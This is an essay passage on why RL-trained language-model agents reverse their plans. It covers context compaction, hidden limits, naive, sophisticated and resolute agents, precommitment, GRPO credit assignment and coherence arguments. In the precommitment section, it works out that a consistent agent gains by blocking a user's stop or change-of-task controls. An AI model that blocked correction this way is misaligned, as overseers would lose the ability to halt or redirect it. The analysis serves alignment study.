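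The reply also works only if the driver can randomise. If the driver can't, the best plan is always to continue, for a payoff of 1. But a driver with that plan gives the two junctions equal credence, so exiting just this once seems to give an expected payoff of 2. Always exiting fails too, since the driver must then be at the first junction and would do better to continue. Wei Dai's post, also titled *The Absent-Minded Driver*, points out that no fixed choice passes the test of Aumann and colleagues. Dai prefers a simpler solution, in which the driver remembers or recomputes the best plan from the start and carries it out.

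Training by gradient steps comes close to that. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that the value of a one-off change at a junction equals the slope of the payoff calculated from the start. For the driver, that slope is 4 − 6p, which is positive when p is below 2/3 and negative when p is above it, so training would move p towards 2/3 from either side rather than towards 1/3.

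Training can stop at a plan that no single change improves, even though a coordinated change would. In an example from Piccione and Rubinstein, an agent forgets its first move and does best by going right twice. If it habitually goes left twice, changing either move alone doesn't help. Finding the best plan under imperfect recall is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method works in every case.

### When an agent's context fills up

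Language models forget because they can read only a limited amount of text at once, called their *context window*. Long tasks overflow it. For example, a coding model in *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) averages 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem. When the history no longer fits, the harness must either truncate it by dropping the oldest part or *compact* it by replacing it with a model-written summary. According to *Beyond Compaction* (2026), truncation can silently remove information that later decisions needed to be coherent. Compaction at regular intervals often happens in the middle of a subgoal.

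Some of the resulting behaviour closely resembles the driver's predicament. In a task from *Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026), a model fires shots at cells. Without a record of its shots, it repeated an earlier one 77–91% of the time and never declined to shoot. An agent in *Memory in the Loop* (2026) had a tool for saving notes but could not see its earlier saves, so it saved the same things again. Without a memory tool or some other aid, the largest model in that experiment forgot as badly as the smallest, so a more capable model alone does not solve the problem.

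In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how compaction affects whole tasks. They took 200 tasks in web search, coding and office work that an agent had solved three times out of three. They stopped a successful run a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, and had one of twelve models cut the history to a tenth of its length. The agent then continued from the summary, with only as many actions as the original run had left. It succeeded 56.7% of the time on average, and 68.5% with the best summariser, Claude Opus 5. Some of the loss may be ordinary variation, because three successes don't guarantee a fourth. The limit on actions also meant that each repeated step left the agent fewer actions to finish the task.

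The agent failed in two main ways. If the summary left out information or progress, the agent tended to repeat work until it ran out of actions. If the summary presented a tentative finding as settled, the agent tended to stop too early.

The effect of compaction depended heavily on where progress was stored. On search tasks, where the evidence is mainly in the history, success fell from 53% after early compaction to 35% after late compaction. On coding tasks, it rose from 64% to 86% because finished work remains in the files. An agent given the files from three quarters of the way through, but no history, still succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 16% when it started from scratch with the same few actions left. So an agent that saves its progress in its environment is less exposed to this cause of reversals.

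Compaction can also make an agent stick to a plan. Piccione and Rubinstein mention an officer who cannot describe the battlefield to the artillery but can send an order to fire. Summaries often work like that order. Most of the 29 compaction prompts surveyed in *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) call for decisions and next steps. For one widely used summariser, 67.7% of the pending work in its summaries had no source in what the environment had returned, and 29 of 35 failed runs were traced to an agent carrying out a particular summary entry. After compaction, the agent couldn't tell a plan the summariser had made up from an established fact.

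Kwon found that such errors are hard to correct. In one example, a note keeps a wrong total of 55 dollars but omits the prices behind it, so the model cannot recalculate when a user points out which part of the sum was wrong. Four of the eight models tested confidently repeated the old figure, while those from OpenAI and Anthropic declined to answer. Corrections usually worked when notes of the same length kept the prices and omitted the total. An agent can therefore reverse a plan because its summary omitted the plan, or fail to revise one because the summary omitted the evidence. A summary can also lose instructions, which affects how agents respond to a changed task.

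The agent's objective is still consistent, because at every step the agent would do best, by its original standard, to maximise its chance of success. But it cannot carry out a plan that requires it to act differently in situations it can no longer tell apart.

Training can improve the summaries. *CompactionRL* (2026) includes them in the rollout, so the reward acts on the summary's tokens as well as the agent's other actions. But *RECAP* (2026) explains that a single score for the whole episode gives each summary only noisy credit, because the summary's effect depends on many later actions and perhaps on further summaries.

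### Hidden limits, length penalties and shared networks

A time limit that the agent can't see creates a similar problem, because the agent can't tell apart situations that call for different choices. The flight agent can buy at step seven, with a 60% chance of getting the right ticket, or check first and buy at step ten, with a 90% chance. If half the training episodes end after step eight and half after step ten, an agent that saw the limit would buy at once in the short episodes and check in the long ones, and would succeed 75% of the time. An agent that can't see the limit succeeds 60% of the time if it always buys at once and 45% if it always checks, so training favours buying at once.

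Hidden limits on episode length can also produce changes of course that only look like reversals. An agent that is still running after the point where short episodes end can infer that it is in a long one, and may start to work more carefully. The best plan from the start would include this change, because it responds to new evidence. But the agent can only make this inference if it knows how many steps it has taken. If truncation removes that information, early and late steps look the same, much like the driver's two junctions. An agent that learned to hurry under short limits may also keep hurrying when it has plenty of time, which is a failure to generalise rather than a change in its objective.

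Length penalties mostly don't harm consistency. If each step subtracts a fixed amount from the score, the steps already taken have lowered the score of every possible continuation equally, so they can't change which continuation is best. The penalty also makes a direct route score higher than a detour to the same outcome, when the two would otherwise score the same.

A penalty that grows faster than the number of steps still gives consistent plans if the agent counts from the start of the episode. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 times the square of the number of steps, and the agent has used five. It can finish quickly, in two more steps with a 60% chance of success, or carefully, in five more with a 90% chance. Counting all its steps, it scores 0.60 − 0.49 = 0.11 for the quick finish and 0.90 − 1.00 = −0.10 for the careful one. If it forgets the first five steps and counts from zero, the scores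 become 0.56 and 0.65, so a memory failure again makes it reverse its plan and choose the careful finish.

Even an agent with a complete history may be unable to use it fully, because it uses the same network parameters in every situation, and adjusting them to improve one choice can alter others. Suppose a network treats two situations at the passenger details form alike. In one, the flight is still available, and the success rates are 90% for carrying on and 30% for restarting, as before. In the other, the flight has sold out, and the rates are 10% and 50%. Restarting lowers the success rate by 60 percentage points in the first situation and raises it by 40 in the second. If the sold-out case is more than 1.5 times as common in training, the best policy available to this network is to restart every time, which throws away good bookings when the flight is still available.

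Bellman's swap would replace the bad restarts and keep the good ones, but this network cannot make that change. Its problem formally resembles the driver's. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023), which is about games and not neural networks, defines an absent-minded player as one whose separate decisions share a single decision rule. Shared parameters usually link decisions less tightly than that, and a larger network, or more training examples that separate the two situations, could loosen the link and remove the needless restarts. Neither would help an agent that applies the variance penalty afresh after the coin shows tails, since a better calculation would only make it take the sure 4 more reliably.

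## How an agent deals with its own future changes of plan

An agent with an inconsistent objective may be able to foresee that it will later want to drop the plan it now prefers. Decision theorists distinguish three ways of dealing with this. A *naive* agent follows whatever plan looks best at the moment and assumes it will carry out the rest. A *sophisticated* agent predicts what it will choose later and picks the best action given those choices. A *resolute* agent keeps to the plan that was best at the start, even if another plan now looks better.

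The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates the difference between naive, sophisticated and resolute agents with the story of Ulysses, who must sail past the Sirens' island. He would most like to hear the Sirens and then sail home, but he knows that their song will make him want to stay forever. A naive Ulysses approaches unbound, intending to go home, but stays on the island. A sophisticated Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast, which is humiliating but gets him home. A resolute Ulysses, in the simple sense given here, would sail past unbound and keep going.

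The three agents also behave differently in Skalse and Abate's gym example, in which a hyperbolic agent wants to buy a membership and exercise, but no longer wants to exercise after paying.

| Agent | At the start | At the gym | Value by the weights at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Buys the membership | Goes home | −1 |
| Sophisticated | Goes home | – | 0 |
| Resolute | Buys the membership | Exercises | 1 |

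### Three definitions and a theorem

Skalse and Abate define the three types for reinforcement learning with any discount function d. Let h be the history of an episode so far and V_n(π, h) the expected value of following policy π from there, with weights that start at d(n):

V_n(π, h) = expected value of d(n)r₁ + d(n + 1)r₂ + d(n + 2)r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward after h. The definitions apply after every possible history:

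- A policy is resolute if no other policy has a higher V_n, where n is the number of steps already taken.
- A policy is naive if each action it takes is the first action of some policy that maximises V₀.
- A policy is sophisticated if each action it takes maximises V₀, given that the same policy will choose all the later actions.

The naive and sophisticated agents restart the discounting at every step, but the resolute agent keeps the original weights. At the gym, the resolute agent therefore values exercising at −16/2 + 30/3 = 2, while the other two value it at −1.

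Skalse and Abate prove that resolute, naive and sophisticated policies all exist whenever episodes have a maximum length. To follow a resolute policy, an agent may need to know how many steps it has taken, because the right action in a given state can depend on that number. It can always follow a naive or sophisticated policy without this information.

According to their theorem, under exponential discounting, any policy that is naive, sophisticated or resolute is all three, and is optimal. Restarting an exponential discount at a later step multiplies all future reward weights by the same factor, so the naive agent keeps to an optimal plan, and the sophisticated agent's backward reasoning is Bellman's recursion. The same result holds without discounting if episodes must end.

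With other discount functions, there may be several sophisticated policies with different values. Ekeland and Lazrak treat the agent at different times as different players in a game, none of whom can bind the next. In their model of economic growth, this game has many equilibria, each leading to a different long-run stock of capital. A sophisticated agent's choices can therefore depend on how it expects to act later.

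### Why keep a plan that no longer looks best?

An agent that foresees its own change of plan can still end up with less than if it had kept to the plan. Jaffray shows this with the urn, where the agent plans to bet on black after heads and yellow after tails but will switch to red when the time comes, because it dislikes unknown probabilities. Suppose a correct bet pays 100 and avoiding red earns a bonus of 2. Before the coin toss, the agent can sign a contract that fixes the same black and yellow bets but pays a bonus of only 1. A sophisticated agent foresees that without the contract it will bet on red and get no bonus, so it signs. Whatever the results of the toss and the draw, it ends up with 1 less than if it had kept to its plan without the contract.

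The philosopher Edward McClennen argued that a rational agent can avoid such losses by being resolute. It would decline the contract and make the bets as planned, without paying anyone to hold it to them. McClennen saw this as cooperation between the agent's present and future selves. His case is stronger for the urn example than for the gym example. With the urn, the later self also gains, since it holds the same bet as under the contract but with a larger bonus. At the gym, the later self values exercising at −1 by its own weights, and it would have had 0 if the agent had never bought the membership.

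The usual objection is that the later self has no reason to comply. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes, illustrates this. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. By the afternoon, drinking it can't affect whether you get the money and will only make you ill. But if you expect to reason this way then, you probably can't form the intention at midnight.

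McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier accept that a rational person would drink the toxin. In their view, being rational means deliberating in the way that serves you best overall, and people who stick to their plans get the million. Many philosophers find this conclusion so implausible that they count it against the theory.

Michael Bratman's defence of sticking to plans is more modest. He advises an agent against changes that it will regret when the plan is over. This gives someone who keeps putting off saving for retirement a reason to start. It doesn't seem to give anyone a reason to drink the toxin, because few people would regret having stayed well.

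It is also unclear what choosing against one's own preferences would mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that if Ulysses cares about keeping his word, this should already count among his preferences, so he is just doing what he most wants when he keeps it. Defenders of resolute choice may instead mean agents that are not really free to choose again later. Jaffray also takes the problem seriously, since the sophisticated plan is the one that selves who don't cooperate would settle on. But he points out that successive selves share some interests and can't hide their intentions from one another, which should make cooperation easier.

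The objection is weaker for a trained policy. A network can output "exercise" at the gym because training made that action likely, without comparing the plans again. Skalse and Abate's resolute policy is just a rule that specifies this action, so the agent needs no motive to follow it. The problem returns if the agent reconsiders its plan in its written reasoning and scores the options by restarted weights.

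### Paying to block a later choice

Ulysses tells his crew to bind him and, if he begs for release, to tighten the ropes, so that his plan doesn't depend on his later self complying. Strotz used this passage from the *Odyssey* as the epigraph to his paper. He called the strategy *precommitment*, which means making a later choice impossible or attaching a penalty to it. His own example was having his salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking the money sooner.

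Precommitment is worth its price if the loss it prevents is large and likely enough. Suppose an agent can pay a cost c to block a later switch that would otherwise happen with probability q. Judged by its present objective, keeping the plan is worth K and switching is worth S. Without the block, the agent expects (1 − q)K + qS. With it, the agent gets K − c. Blocking is therefore better if

q(K − S) > c

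In the gym example, K is 1, S is −1 and q is 1, so buying the membership with a binding contract to exercise is better than buying it without one if the contract costs less than 2. But the agent can also go home, which is worth 0, so it should pay less than 1 for the contract. If the contract costs more than 1, going home is better.

The inequality also assumes that the block stops only bad switches. In the flight task, an agent could disable its search tool after choosing the 9:40 flight, to keep itself from starting over for no reason. Suppose it would otherwise restart needlessly in 10% of episodes, cutting its chance of success in them from 90% to 30%. Blocking those restarts would raise its overall success rate by 6 percentage points. But if the flight sells out in another 20% of episodes, and a new search would then raise the chance of success from 10% to 50%, blocking those searches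 would lower the overall rate by 8 points. The block would then cause a net loss of 2 points, even if it had no other drawback. Strotz thought that uncertainty of this kind explains why people don't precommit more often, since they also pay to keep their options open.

Lesmana and Pun (2021), in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, similarly argue that an agent acting for a person should keep its plan open to re-evaluation, because over a long task the world may change in ways the agent didn't expect. However, a complete policy already specifies what to do in every situation the agent foresaw, so their argument mainly concerns events the agent left out of its model.

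A time-consistent agent that can carry out its policy never needs to precommit against itself. If it now prefers keeping the plan to switching and learns nothing new, it will still prefer this later, so q is zero. If it learns something that makes it switch, the switch is also an improvement by its present standard, so K − S is negative. In both cases the left side of the inequality is at most zero. An agent that expects to forget its plan could still gain by writing it down or blocking a likely mistake.

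Consistency gives no such guarantee about other people. If an agent's objective is to buy a flight ticket to Zurich, a user who might press stop or ask for a train instead can lower its chance of success, just as an unreliable later self could. The same inequality determines when blocking the user would benefit the agent. A corrigible agent would leave the user's controls alone even then. So an agent can be perfectly consistent and still have a reason to resist correction, unless its objective is to do what the user currently wants.

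### Which kind of agent does training produce?

A learner could end up as any of the three types in the gym example, depending on how the training method scores its choices.

Suppose the method runs complete episodes, scores them with the weights that apply at the start, and makes the actions in high-scoring episodes more likely. Buying and exercising scores 1, going straight home scores 0, and buying and then going home scores −1. If the agent buys, exercising always scores 2 points more than going home. The method never uses the weights the agent would have if it started afresh at the gym, so the best policy it can find is the resolute one.

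A method that works backwards and restarts the weights in each state first compares the actions at the gym. Exercising is worth −1 and going home is worth 0, so it chooses going home. Given that choice, buying the membership is worth −1 and not buying is worth 0, so it learns not to buy, which is the sophisticated policy.

An agent behaves naively when it replans at every step and ignores what it will do later. The program that Lamont and colleagues tested did this when it kept postponing its large reward.

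Lesmana and Pun's theory supports the main distinction. For an inconsistent objective, finding the policy that is best at time 0 gives the precommitted plan. Their own method, *backward policy iteration*, gives the sophisticated plan by improving the last decision first, then the one before it given the last, and so on. The value of the rest of the plan depends on the point from which the agent evaluates it, so the method has to correct for this at each step. Exercising is worth −1 when evaluated at the gym but adds 2 to the plan's value when evaluated at the start, so the correction is 3.

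These results don't clearly extend to the methods people use in practice. Lesmana and Pun note that it is unclear whether earlier gradient methods for variance-related objectives reach the sophisticated policy, partly because they use randomised policies and adjust shared parameters. Q-learning, a method that learns the value of each action, has a version adapted to hyperbolic discounting, but nobody has established what kind of optimum, if any, that version's policy reaches.

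Direct optimisation can also miss the resolute plan. If the agent currently exercises with probability e after buying, buying is worth −1 + 2e by the weights at the start. When e is below one half, training makes the agent less likely to buy, even though it also makes the agent more likely to exercise when it does buy. With limited rollouts, the agent may stop buying before it has learned to exercise. It then behaves like a sophisticated agent, although the resolute plan scores higher on the training objective.

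Another complication is that the environment may respond to the policy itself. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports a result by Bell and colleagues (2021) that agents that learn action values in such environments can settle only on *ratifiable* policies. These are policies whose actions still look best once the agent has adopted them, and the optimal policy may not be among them. If the billionaire in the toxin puzzle could read the agent's policy, such an agent would learn not to drink and never get the million. Comparing whole policies would favour drinking, but GRPO compares rollouts of the same policy. If the payment depends only on the policy, rollouts in which the agent drinks will on average score lower than those in which it doesn't, so GRPO would also teach the agent not to drink.

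### From naive to sophisticated in T − 1 rounds

A naive agent can become sophisticated through repeated experience of its own lapses. Hu and Zhou (2024), in *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*, studied agents that must decide when to stop, such as a gambler who plans to leave after losing and play on after winning, but then does the opposite. In each round of their training procedure, the agent observes what it did at every later point, assumes it will do the same again, and chooses its best current action accordingly. They prove that in a problem with T periods, the agent reaches the sophisticated strategy after at most T − 1 rounds.

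For example, suppose an agent has to do an unpleasant task by day 3. The task takes 4 units of effort on day 0, 7 on day 1, 12 on day 2 and 20 on day 3, and the agent gives any later effort half the weight of effort today. Here T is 3, so two rounds should be enough. The table shows the agent's choice on each day if it hasn't yet done the task.

| Strategy | Day 0 | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Cost paid |
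|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Wait | Wait | Wait | Do it | 20 |
| After round 1 | Do it | Do it | Wait | Do it | 4 |
| After round 2 | Wait | Do it | Wait | Do it | 7 |

The naive agent always expects to do the task tomorrow, when the cost seems lower because the agent halves future costs. In round 1, it learns that it actually waits until day 3, so it compares 4 now with half of 20 and does the task at once. In round 2, it learns that it would do the task on day 1, so it waits a day, because half of 7 is less than 4. Its strategy is now sophisticated, but the task costs it 7 instead of the 4 it cost after round 1.

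The proof works backwards from the deadline. The agent has no choice on the last day, so it predicts that day correctly and its decision on the day before is already right. Each round then makes at least one earlier decision correct. Many problems need fewer rounds, and Hu and Zhou measure how inconsistent the agent's preferences are by the number of rounds required. When preferences distorted probabilities, stronger distortion required more rounds.

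This training is much more exact than what language models receive. The agent observes its behaviour at every decision point, including those it rarely reaches, and finds the best response each time. It also restarts its evaluation at every step, whereas GRPO scores a whole rollout once.

If training were perfect, all three types of agent would act alike when trained on an undiscounted outcome reward. In practice, an agent that learns to avoid a payment form it often fills in wrongly is planning around its own likely mistakes, as a sophisticated agent would.

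An agent that keeps its plans under this objective may therefore behave differently if developers change the objective. Lesmana and Pun warn that any change to a consistent objective can make it inconsistent. Strotz drew a similar distinction between people whose upbringing changes how they weigh the future and people who only learn to behave consistently. He expected the second group to lapse occasionally into "splurges, binges, and extravagances".

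## How end-of-task rewards act on plan reversals

Language-model agents usually train on an objective that gives a perfect agent no reason to reverse its plans. Real agents start out far from perfect, so in practice it matters whether training updates make them reverse their plans less often.

GRPO never scores a plan as such. In the flight task, a plan consists of an early choice, such as picking the 9:40 flight at step three, and the later actions that carry it out. The probability that the policy produces these actions is the product of their separate probabilities, each given everything that came before. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the update splits into one term per step. Leaving aside the limits on its size, it moves the network's parameters in the direction

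A × [slope of log π(a₁ | h₁) + slope of log π(a₂ | h₂) + …]

A is the rollout's advantage, and π(a_t | h_t) is the probability of action a_t after history h_t. If the rollout ends with a ticket, A is positive, and the update makes the agent more likely to pick the 9:40 flight and, once it has picked it, to open the form, fill it in and pay. The later histories contain the earlier choice, so at step six the network learns to carry on with a flight it has already picked. The same parameters handle every flight and many other tasks, so the agent could develop a general habit of finishing whatever the context shows it has begun.

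If a rollout drops the flight at step six and runs out of steps, the advantage A is negative, and training makes everything in that rollout less likely, including the restart. But among rollouts that share the first five steps, the ones that carry on succeed more often than the ones that restart, and the policy eventually learns from this difference. Chen and colleagues cite a finding that GRPO implicitly scores individual steps when it compares rollouts within a group.

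### Longer tasks

Suppose a task needs n steps with none to spare, and the agent reverses its plan with probability r at each step after the first. A single reversal is then fatal, so the agent has to keep to its plan n − 1 times in a row:

success rate = (1 − r)^(n − 1)

The table compares two lengths.

| | 5 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate if r = 0.1 | 66% | 0.6% |
| Groups of eight rollouts that contain both successes and failures, if r = 0.1 | 97% | 4% |
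| Highest r that still gives a 50% success rate | 16% | 1.4% |

To succeed on the long task, the agent must make far fewer reversals, but at first it also has less chance to learn this. With r at 0.1, 96% of the groups for the 50-step task contain only failures, so every advantage in them is zero. If r has already fallen to 0.02, the agent succeeds 37% of the time and 98% of groups contain both successes and failures. The pressure against reversals is therefore strongest on tasks that the agent sometimes finishes. An agent that starts on tasks far beyond its ability may get almost no training against reversals, however much they lower its success rate.

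The formula assumes that reversals are independent. Chen and colleagues call the equivalent assumption about errors a useful null model, and describe evidence that real agents depart from it. In Vending-Bench, where an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business, capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a "meltdown" loop and rarely recovered. Such clustering changes the calculation a lot. If one rollout in ten reversed at every step and the other nine never did, the average rate would still be 0.1, but the agent would succeed 90% of the time at any task length.

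### When changing the plan pays

Suppose the agent's first plan is hopeless one time in five and otherwise always works, and a restart works nine times in ten. An agent that never revises its plan succeeds 80% of the time. One that restarts only when it finds evidence that its plan is hopeless succeeds 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 98% of the time. Training on the outcome would favour the agent that revises, so the reward penalises only reversals that make success less likely.

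The result depends on how well a restart works and on whether the agent can recognise a hopeless plan.

| Policy | Success if restarts work 90% of the time | Success if restarts work 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Never restart | 80% | 80% |
| Restart if the plan is hopeless | 98% | 90% |
| Always restart once | 90% | 50% |

An agent that can't tell good plans from hopeless ones does best by always restarting when restarts are reliable and never restarting when they aren't. The same training method could therefore produce an agent that keeps abandoning its plans or one that never does, depending on how reliable restarts are.

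Experiments on how often agents should replan also give mixed results. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) tested language-model agents that had not trained on the tasks and found that they did best when they replanned at an intermediate frequency. Replanning too often made their behaviour unstable. But in *PilotRL* (2025), a model trained to follow and update a global plan did best when it updated the plan at every step. Updating only every five steps lowered its success rate by about 15% on BabyAI, a set of instruction-following tasks in a grid world, and produced longer routes. These results are compatible, because an agent can update its plan at every step while changing little of it. *PilotRL*'s model had also trained with an update at every step, so less frequent updates may have put it at a disadvantage.

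Agents often depart from their own plans. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) asked agents to write a plan and then act step by step. Across three benchmarks, the agents preserved the plan's structure in only 22–45% of runs. Software that enforced the declared structure raised success from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld's household tasks, which suggests that many departures hurt performance. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in real software, success rose only from 36% to 44%. A bug fix may depend more on what the agent discovers along the way, which would make departures from the original plan more useful.

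*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that one round of replanning after exploring a website substantially improved agents' success, even though the new plans resembled human-written plans less than the original ones had.

Encouraging an agent to commit to a plan doesn't necessarily help either. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) ran agents repeatedly on the same questions and compared their behaviour. Runs varied 28% less with a prompt to commit than with a filler prompt of the same length, but the difference in variability from the standard agent was not significant, and accuracy did not improve. They measured agreement between runs, not persistence within one, but in both cases an agent can be stable and wrong. An outcome reward at least penalises stable failure, provided that another rollout in the group succeeds.

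### Where the pressure is missing

As long as the agent has steps to spare, the outcome reward doesn't penalise switching between equally good flights. Even a few spare steps can remove most of the pressure against reversals. In the same 50-step task, with r still at 0.1 but each reversal wasting only one step, the agent succeeds 0.6% of the time with no spare steps, 54% with five and 97% with ten. An agent with a 60-step budget makes about five reversals in a typical episode, but would raise its success rate by only three percentage points if it stopped making them. A length penalty would restore some of the pressure.

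If no web page ever fails during training, the agent also gets no practice at telling a temporary fault from a hopeless plan.

Even where reversals lower the success rate, noise can hide the effect. Suppose a certain kind of reversal occurs in 10% of rollouts and lowers the chance of success from 50% to 45%. It takes about 4,400 rollouts, or 550 groups of eight, for the difference to reach twice its standard error. Training doesn't need to pass a significance test, but it has to average over the same noise for this and every other habit of the agent at the same time.

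*Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which actions caused a result. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on this problem, Zhang (2026) estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is about 100 times worse in a 100-turn task than in single-turn reasoning. In one reported set-up for fixing software, attempts averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, and each attempt received a single score. Zhang also describes an "echo trap", in which agents trained this way settle into repetitive behaviour because the signal is too noisy to separate productive actions from redundant ones. Outcome training can therefore make an agent's behaviour more regular without making its plans better.

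Several methods try to work out from the same final score which parts of a rollout deserve credit. In *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026), the agent periodically summarises its work and cites the earlier turns that mattered. The training program then looks for similar turns in the other rollouts of the group. If at least two successful rollouts cite a turn and no failed one does, the turn gets a larger positive advantage. A turn that only failed rollouts cite can get a larger negative one, and a turn cited by both gets no extra weight. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that require many searches, the method beat the strongest rival training methods by 8.5 percentage points with a smaller model and 5.6 with a larger one. But turns that the agent doesn't cite keep their ordinary advantage, so a pointless change of plan in a successful rollout still gets some credit.

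Comparing individual steps also adds noise, so *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes step-level and episode-level credit in proportions that depend on how improbable the model's response was.

Plan reversals are even harder to separate from plan revisions because, as Zhang proves, a text log may not show even whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose that after identical text, an agent restarts in half of its episodes and carries on in the other half, and always gets the ticket. A hidden fault might have made carrying on fail in the episodes where the agent restarted, in which case restarting helped. Or restarting might have failed in the episodes where the agent carried on, in which case it would have hurt. The log would be the same in both cases. Developers can find out by restoring the exact situation before the decision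 and trying both actions, which gives an unbiased estimate of the difference. This is feasible on a simulated airline site but usually not on a live one.

### Does training remove incoherence?

*Coherence arguments* apply more broadly to agents under pressure to perform well. A strategy is *dominated* if it leaves an agent worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none. According to these arguments, an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless it acts as if it were maximising expected utility, the average of some fixed value of outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Capable agents should therefore come to look like maximisers. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) cautiously describes this as a non-zero pressure towards coherence on agents that already have some goal-directedness.

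The standard illustration is an agent with circular preferences that pays a little money for each of a series of swaps and ends up with what it had at the start. In the flight task, a tight step budget has the same effect, even though nobody offers such swaps. An agent that switches from the direct flight to the connecting one and back again ends up with its original choice and fewer steps left.

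In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (posting as EJT) replied that no theorem supports the claim. The best-known candidate, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, states that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. It doesn't mention dominated strategies. One axiom, *completeness*, requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album may have no preference without being exactly indifferent, since adding a dollar to the egg might not make them prefer it.

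Such an agent could give up the egg and a dollar for the album, then give up the album for the egg alone, and so lose a dollar. But it can avoid this loss by following a rule never to choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Thornley shows that the rule never makes the agent act against its strict preferences if those preferences are transitive and the agent knows which choices are coming and can reason ahead. The rule is a form of consistency over time, because it ties the agent's choice to what it gave up earlier. Training that penalised the loss of the dollar could teach the agent the rule without giving it complete preferences. But the agent would need to remember what it had turned down, so a bad summary of its history could lead it to break the rule.

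Shah made a different objection in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, which is that any behaviour maximises some utility function. We can construct one by assigning 1 to whatever the agent does in each situation and 0 to everything else. Even an agent that switches flights forever maximises such a function, so coherence in this sense rules out no behaviour. Grace (2021) answered that an agent whose own preferences conflict will still face pressure to resolve the conflict, however its behaviour looks from outside.

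Shah's construction can justify any switching between plans by assigning a reward to the switching itself, so it doesn't work if only the final result has value. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* makes this assumption by setting the reward at every earlier step to zero, as an outcome reward does. Suppose an agent can get either of two tickets with certainty. At step six it gives up ticket B to pursue ticket A, and at step seven it gives up A to pursue B. If only the final ticket counts, both choices can be optimal only if the tickets are equally good, in which case the reversal did no harm.

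Training can select for different behaviour when rewards depend on more than outcomes. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) considers agents that must not take certain actions, however large the benefit. Developers might train such an agent by penalising it for prescribing a headache pill with a 50% chance of killing the patient, even when the patient survives and the headache goes away. The agent would lose reward by maximising the expected value of outcomes, so training would not select for that behaviour.

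Barrington's example shows that this kind of agent can also be inconsistent over time. Ronnie must not kill but may take a 1% risk of killing if enough is at stake. He points a revolver with one bullet in its 100 chambers at Amber. If the bullet is in chamber 1, firing would kill Amber but save many other people. Otherwise it would only frighten her. Ronnie should fire if he doesn't know where the bullet is. If he learned that it was in chamber 1, he would have a duty not to fire, and if he learned that it was elsewhere, firing would achieve nothing. He would therefore drop his plan whatever he learned, and training him with a reward based on these rules would not change that. The usual reward of 1 or 0 for a valid ticket isn't based on such rules, so Barrington's argument doesn't weaken its pressure against reversals that lower the expected reward.

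Measurements of current models give the broader claim mixed support. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found fewer circular preferences in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.67 across 20 models on questions from Quora. When models with a strong bias toward an option's position were excluded, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) found that the coherence of probability forecasts varied considerably among recent models. In the one model tested more closely, forecasts became less coherent as the task grew more demanding. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) found preferences more orderly on subjects such as saving lives than on religion or personal freedom, where the training text contains more disagreement. It concluded that the models had mostly inherited regularities from their data.

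Results on longer work are less favourable to the claim. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) split models' errors into a consistent part and a part that varies between attempts. The varying part was a larger share of the errors when models reasoned for longer, including on agentic coding tasks, although larger reasoning budgets reduced it. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, expect long tasks to reward stable responses to setbacks, but note that models' personas still drift over long sessions. Comparisons between models also can't separate the effect of outcome rewards from those of size, data and other training. Some developers train models directly to answer consistently, which could raise coherence without long tasks.

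An agent that learns to keep its plans through outcome training need not want the reward, or even the outcome that earns it. Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens the computations that led to it and does not automatically become the agent's goal. If an agent is rewarded only for reaching a certain place, and that place contains the only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. The argument covers policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO, but Turner did not analyse pretrained language models. These models already have a concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen reasoning about reward if such reasoning occurs in successful rollouts.

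An agent that reliably books flights might have learned to finish whatever it starts rather than to pursue the ticket, since both can earn the same reward in training.

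## What learned backtracking in reasoning models shows

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working, often at great length, before they answer. Developers train many of them with outcome rewards, yet in their working these models often try one approach, abandon it and try another. This behavior is hard to reconcile with the idea that scoring only the result produces agents that stick rigidly to their plans.

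Researchers call this behaviour *backtracking* and often study it with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. With the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. A model might instead start with 30 + 4 = 34, find no way to get from 34 to 32 using 25 and 3, and go back to the beginning.

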